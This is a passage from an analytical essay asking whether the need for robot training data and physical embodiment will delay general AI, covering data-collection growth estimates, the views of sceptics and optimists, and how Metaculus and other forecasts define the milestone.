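Goldberg's 100,000 years of reading is about 877 million hours, counting day and night. Yang reports that one California company, Micro1, receives more than 160,000 hours of video a month from about 4,000 people in 71 countries, who strap phones to their heads and film themselves cooking, cleaning or gardening. Using this company's figure as the present rate gives 1.92 million hours a year. $g$ is $\ln 2$, or 0.693, for yearly doubling and $\ln 10$, or 2.303, for tenfold yearly growth.

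| Hours needed | Constant rate | Doubling every year | Tenfold every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 5 years | 2.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 877 million | 457 years | 8.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 10 billion | 5,208 years | 11.8 years | 4.1 years |
| 88 billion | 45,700 years | 15.0 years | 5.0 years |

The time needed to collect enough data depends far more on how fast collection grows than on how much data is needed. At a constant rate, a hundred times as much data takes a hundred times as long to collect, but if the rate doubles every year, needing a hundred times Goldberg's figure adds less than seven years.

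People who know the field disagree widely about how much data robots will need. Goldberg thinks they need much more than language models do, as he told UC Berkeley News in an interview that appears in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). Arian Sadeghi of Micro1 says "probably billions of hours" for simple household chores alone, though he sells such data and so has a reason to name a large number. But with yearly doubling, reaching ten billion hours would take only about three years longer than reaching one billion.

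Fast growth can't continue for long without a great many people. Micro1 asks each contributor for at least ten hours a week. At that pace, a firm that doubled its collection every year would need over a million people by the time it reached 877 million hours, and one that grew tenfold every year would need almost four million. Cost is less of an obstacle. At the wages Yang reports, between $5 and $20 an hour depending on the region, 877 million hours would cost between $4 billion and $18 billion, excluding checking and labelling. Large technology companies could afford that if they were confident it would work. The whole industry also collects more than one firm does, so 457 years isn't a realistic forecast.

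### Why hours are a poor unit

The formula counts every hour of footage equally, but Ravi Rajalingam, who founded the data company Objectways, finds only about half of the submitted footage usable. At a constant collection rate, halving the usable footage raises the estimate from 457 years to 913. If collection doubles every year, it adds only one year.

It is a much bigger problem if the hours lack a necessary kind of data. For example, if a robot needs to know how hard to grip, no amount of video is enough, and the formula gives a date for something that will not happen. Fewer hours from grippers with force sensors might solve the problem much sooner. Rutav Shah, a robotics researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks robots mainly lack a person's lifelong intuition about forces, friction and uncertainty.

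The number of hours needed also depends on how well they are chosen. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, the model learned more from three well-chosen types of question than from a wider mixture, whatever the amount of training. Training on 5,000 questions of those three types produced more than three quarters of the improvement that 25,000 did. NVIDIA reported in February 2026 that adding just over 20,000 hours of first-person video raised success by more than 50% on tasks such as unscrewing bottle caps and using a syringe. Micro1 collects that much video in four days. The first hours of a new kind of data often help far more than later ones, so multiplying the total hours by an average value would give the wrong answer.

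No one knows what kind of data will be most useful in a few years, either. Puneet Jindal, whose company Labellerr AI films factory workers in India, told Yang that robotics laboratories feel unsure what data they will need in 12 months. Better simulators, or software that turns ordinary online video into first-person video, could replace much of the filming. The formula still shows that a very large data requirement doesn't by itself imply a very long delay, so people who predict a long delay need some other reason.

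### Those who expect a block

Dreyfus argued that a network without human needs and a human body will generalise differently from people. This suggests that AI without a body will never be general, but generalising differently needn't mean generalising worse. GPT-6 Astra solves mathematical problems, though it may not do so as a person does. The objection is weaker for physical work, because people build kitchens and tools to suit human habits, and a robot that notices the wrong things in a kitchen may be useless or dangerous.

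In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued that no computer, even one with a robot body, will ever match human intelligence. On their account, human intelligence belongs to a complex system, the brain and body together, whose behaviour keeps changing and depends on its surroundings. They argued that computers can run only mathematical models, and that while such models describe simple systems well enough to build machines from them, nobody can write an adequate one for the brain and body.

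Landgrebe and Smith's argument is weakest where it assumes that matching the brain's abilities requires modelling the brain. An aircraft flies without a model of a bird, and a network can produce good answers without a model of the brain. They also argued that machines would not master human language, but within months of their book's appearance chatbots were holding conversations that most users found fluent. They could reply that chatbots imitate conversation without understanding it, but that would leave open whether AI can do people's jobs.

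### Those who want new methods

Yann LeCun was still saying in September 2026 that today's language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reports in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. He argues that the physical world is continuous and full of details nobody can predict, so a system that learns by predicting one word after another is badly suited to it. He would rather build on networks such as V-JEPA, which predict compressed descriptions of a scene.

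In her November 2025 essay *From Words to Worlds*, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, co-founder of the company World Labs, argues that AI lacks spatial intelligence, the ability to perceive, imagine and act in three-dimensional space. She wants to develop it through world models that generate scenes with consistent geometry and physics and that respond to actions.

LeCun and Li think that present methods can't produce general AI but that new ones eventually will. Their position is hard to test, because the length of the delay depends on when somebody invents the right method. Some of their predictions have also turned out wrong. In a 2022 interview, LeCun said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. Chatbots were soon answering questions about such situations correctly.

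He could fairly reply that describing a moving object is easier than moving one. But language models have also become harder to distinguish from their proposed replacements. Companies now train language models on images, video and key presses, and improve them by trial and error. If companies keep adding what LeCun and Li recommend, the new methods may become part of existing systems with little delay.

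### Those who expect a long wait for robots

Goldberg, who doesn't claim that AI needs a body, said in the 2025 interview that robots able to perform surgery or serve as butlers would not arrive in two years, five years "or even 10 years". His main reason is that robots lack the necessary dexterity. He thinks simulation and film have not supplied the data needed for useful manual tasks, and that remote control collects it too slowly. He expects routine form-filling to be automated first and the skilled trades to be safe for a long time.

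Brooks gives a more specific reason in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). Human hands contain thousands of touch sensors that people rely on constantly when handling things. In his view, companies that train robots only on video and movements are collecting the wrong data, because nobody has yet found a good way to record and use touch on that scale. If he is right, billions more hours of video would bring robots little closer to human dexterity.

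The best evidence against both arguments is how much robots have done without touch. Xiaomi's robots succeeded fairly often at tidying unfamiliar rooms after training mainly on images and movement, and Generalist announced its 99% success rates seven months after Goldberg and Brooks made these arguments. Generalist's robots did repetitive jobs, so their success doesn't refute a forecast about robot butlers. But the difficulty of collecting data that Goldberg described applies mostly to remote control, which companies now rely on less. Brooks's argument is stronger because it concerns the kind of data companies collect. Even so, touch sensors may improve as quickly as the rest of the robot.

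### Those who expect robots to follow quickly

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a much shorter delay in its scenario *AI 2027* (2025). In the scenario, AI systems first automate programming, then all of AI research. Neither task needs a body, since an AI researcher mostly writes code and runs experiments on computers, so it can learn from real results there. The resulting systems are far more capable than people, and they design robots and organise their production. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a colleague estimated that the length of the software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to four and a half months.

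In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought expect AI to start doing physical work by directing human workers. An AI system without hands could guide someone with a camera and an earpiece through an unfamiliar repair. Later, robots would build factories that make more robots, and production would grow faster as the robots multiplied. Directing workers could also ease the shortage of data, because each camera would record a person doing a real job along with the instructions they followed.

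The main objection is that some physical knowledge comes only from trials, and trials take time. Even a highly intelligent system can't make glue dry faster or learn how a new gripper wears out without using one. It could lower $D$ in the formula by learning more from each hour, and raise $g$ by organising collection better, but it could not reduce the time to zero. Davidson and Hadshar could answer that a million robots can run a million trials at once, but somebody has to build the robots first, and the early ones may not be good enough to create demand for a million.

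For general AI to arrive quickly, AI research must also be automated soon. A steady trend in software tasks doesn't guarantee that, because research involves choosing problems as well as solving them. And if robots need better hands as well as better software, progress will be limited by the pace of engineering and manufacturing, which even excellent advice can only partly speed up.

### What the forecasts count

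People who give dates for general AI often define it differently. The forecasting site Metaculus has two well-known questions on the subject. In the question on "weakly general" AI, a single system must pass a conversation test, a set of language puzzles and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game, none of which requires a robot. In the question on the "first general AI system", the tasks include assembling a complicated scale model of a car, given written instructions and suitable robot hardware.

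In late July 2026, Metaculus's median forecast was August 2028 for the weak version of its general AI question and October 2032 for the stronger one. The stronger version requires a robot to assemble a model car, but it also sets harder tests of conversation, knowledge and programming. The gap of about four years is therefore closer to an upper estimate of the delay these forecasters attribute to the robotic task.

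The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel about a different milestone, AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave 2050 and the median forecaster with an outstanding record gave 2047, even though this milestone doesn't require anyone to build a robot. Both dates are conditional on such AI arriving before 2100.

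These dates are much later than Metaculus's, but the lack of a body doesn't explain why, because the definition leaves out most physical work. Part of the reason is the word "every", since a system could surpass most accountants, lawyers and programmers and still fail in one obscure profession. The institute's panel may also be more sceptical than Metaculus's forecasters.

The definitions also require little physical ability. A system could meet the institute's definition without being able to pick up a cup. Even on Metaculus's stronger question, a robot could pass by assembling one kit on a workbench, which is much easier than repairing a leaking pipe in a stranger's house.
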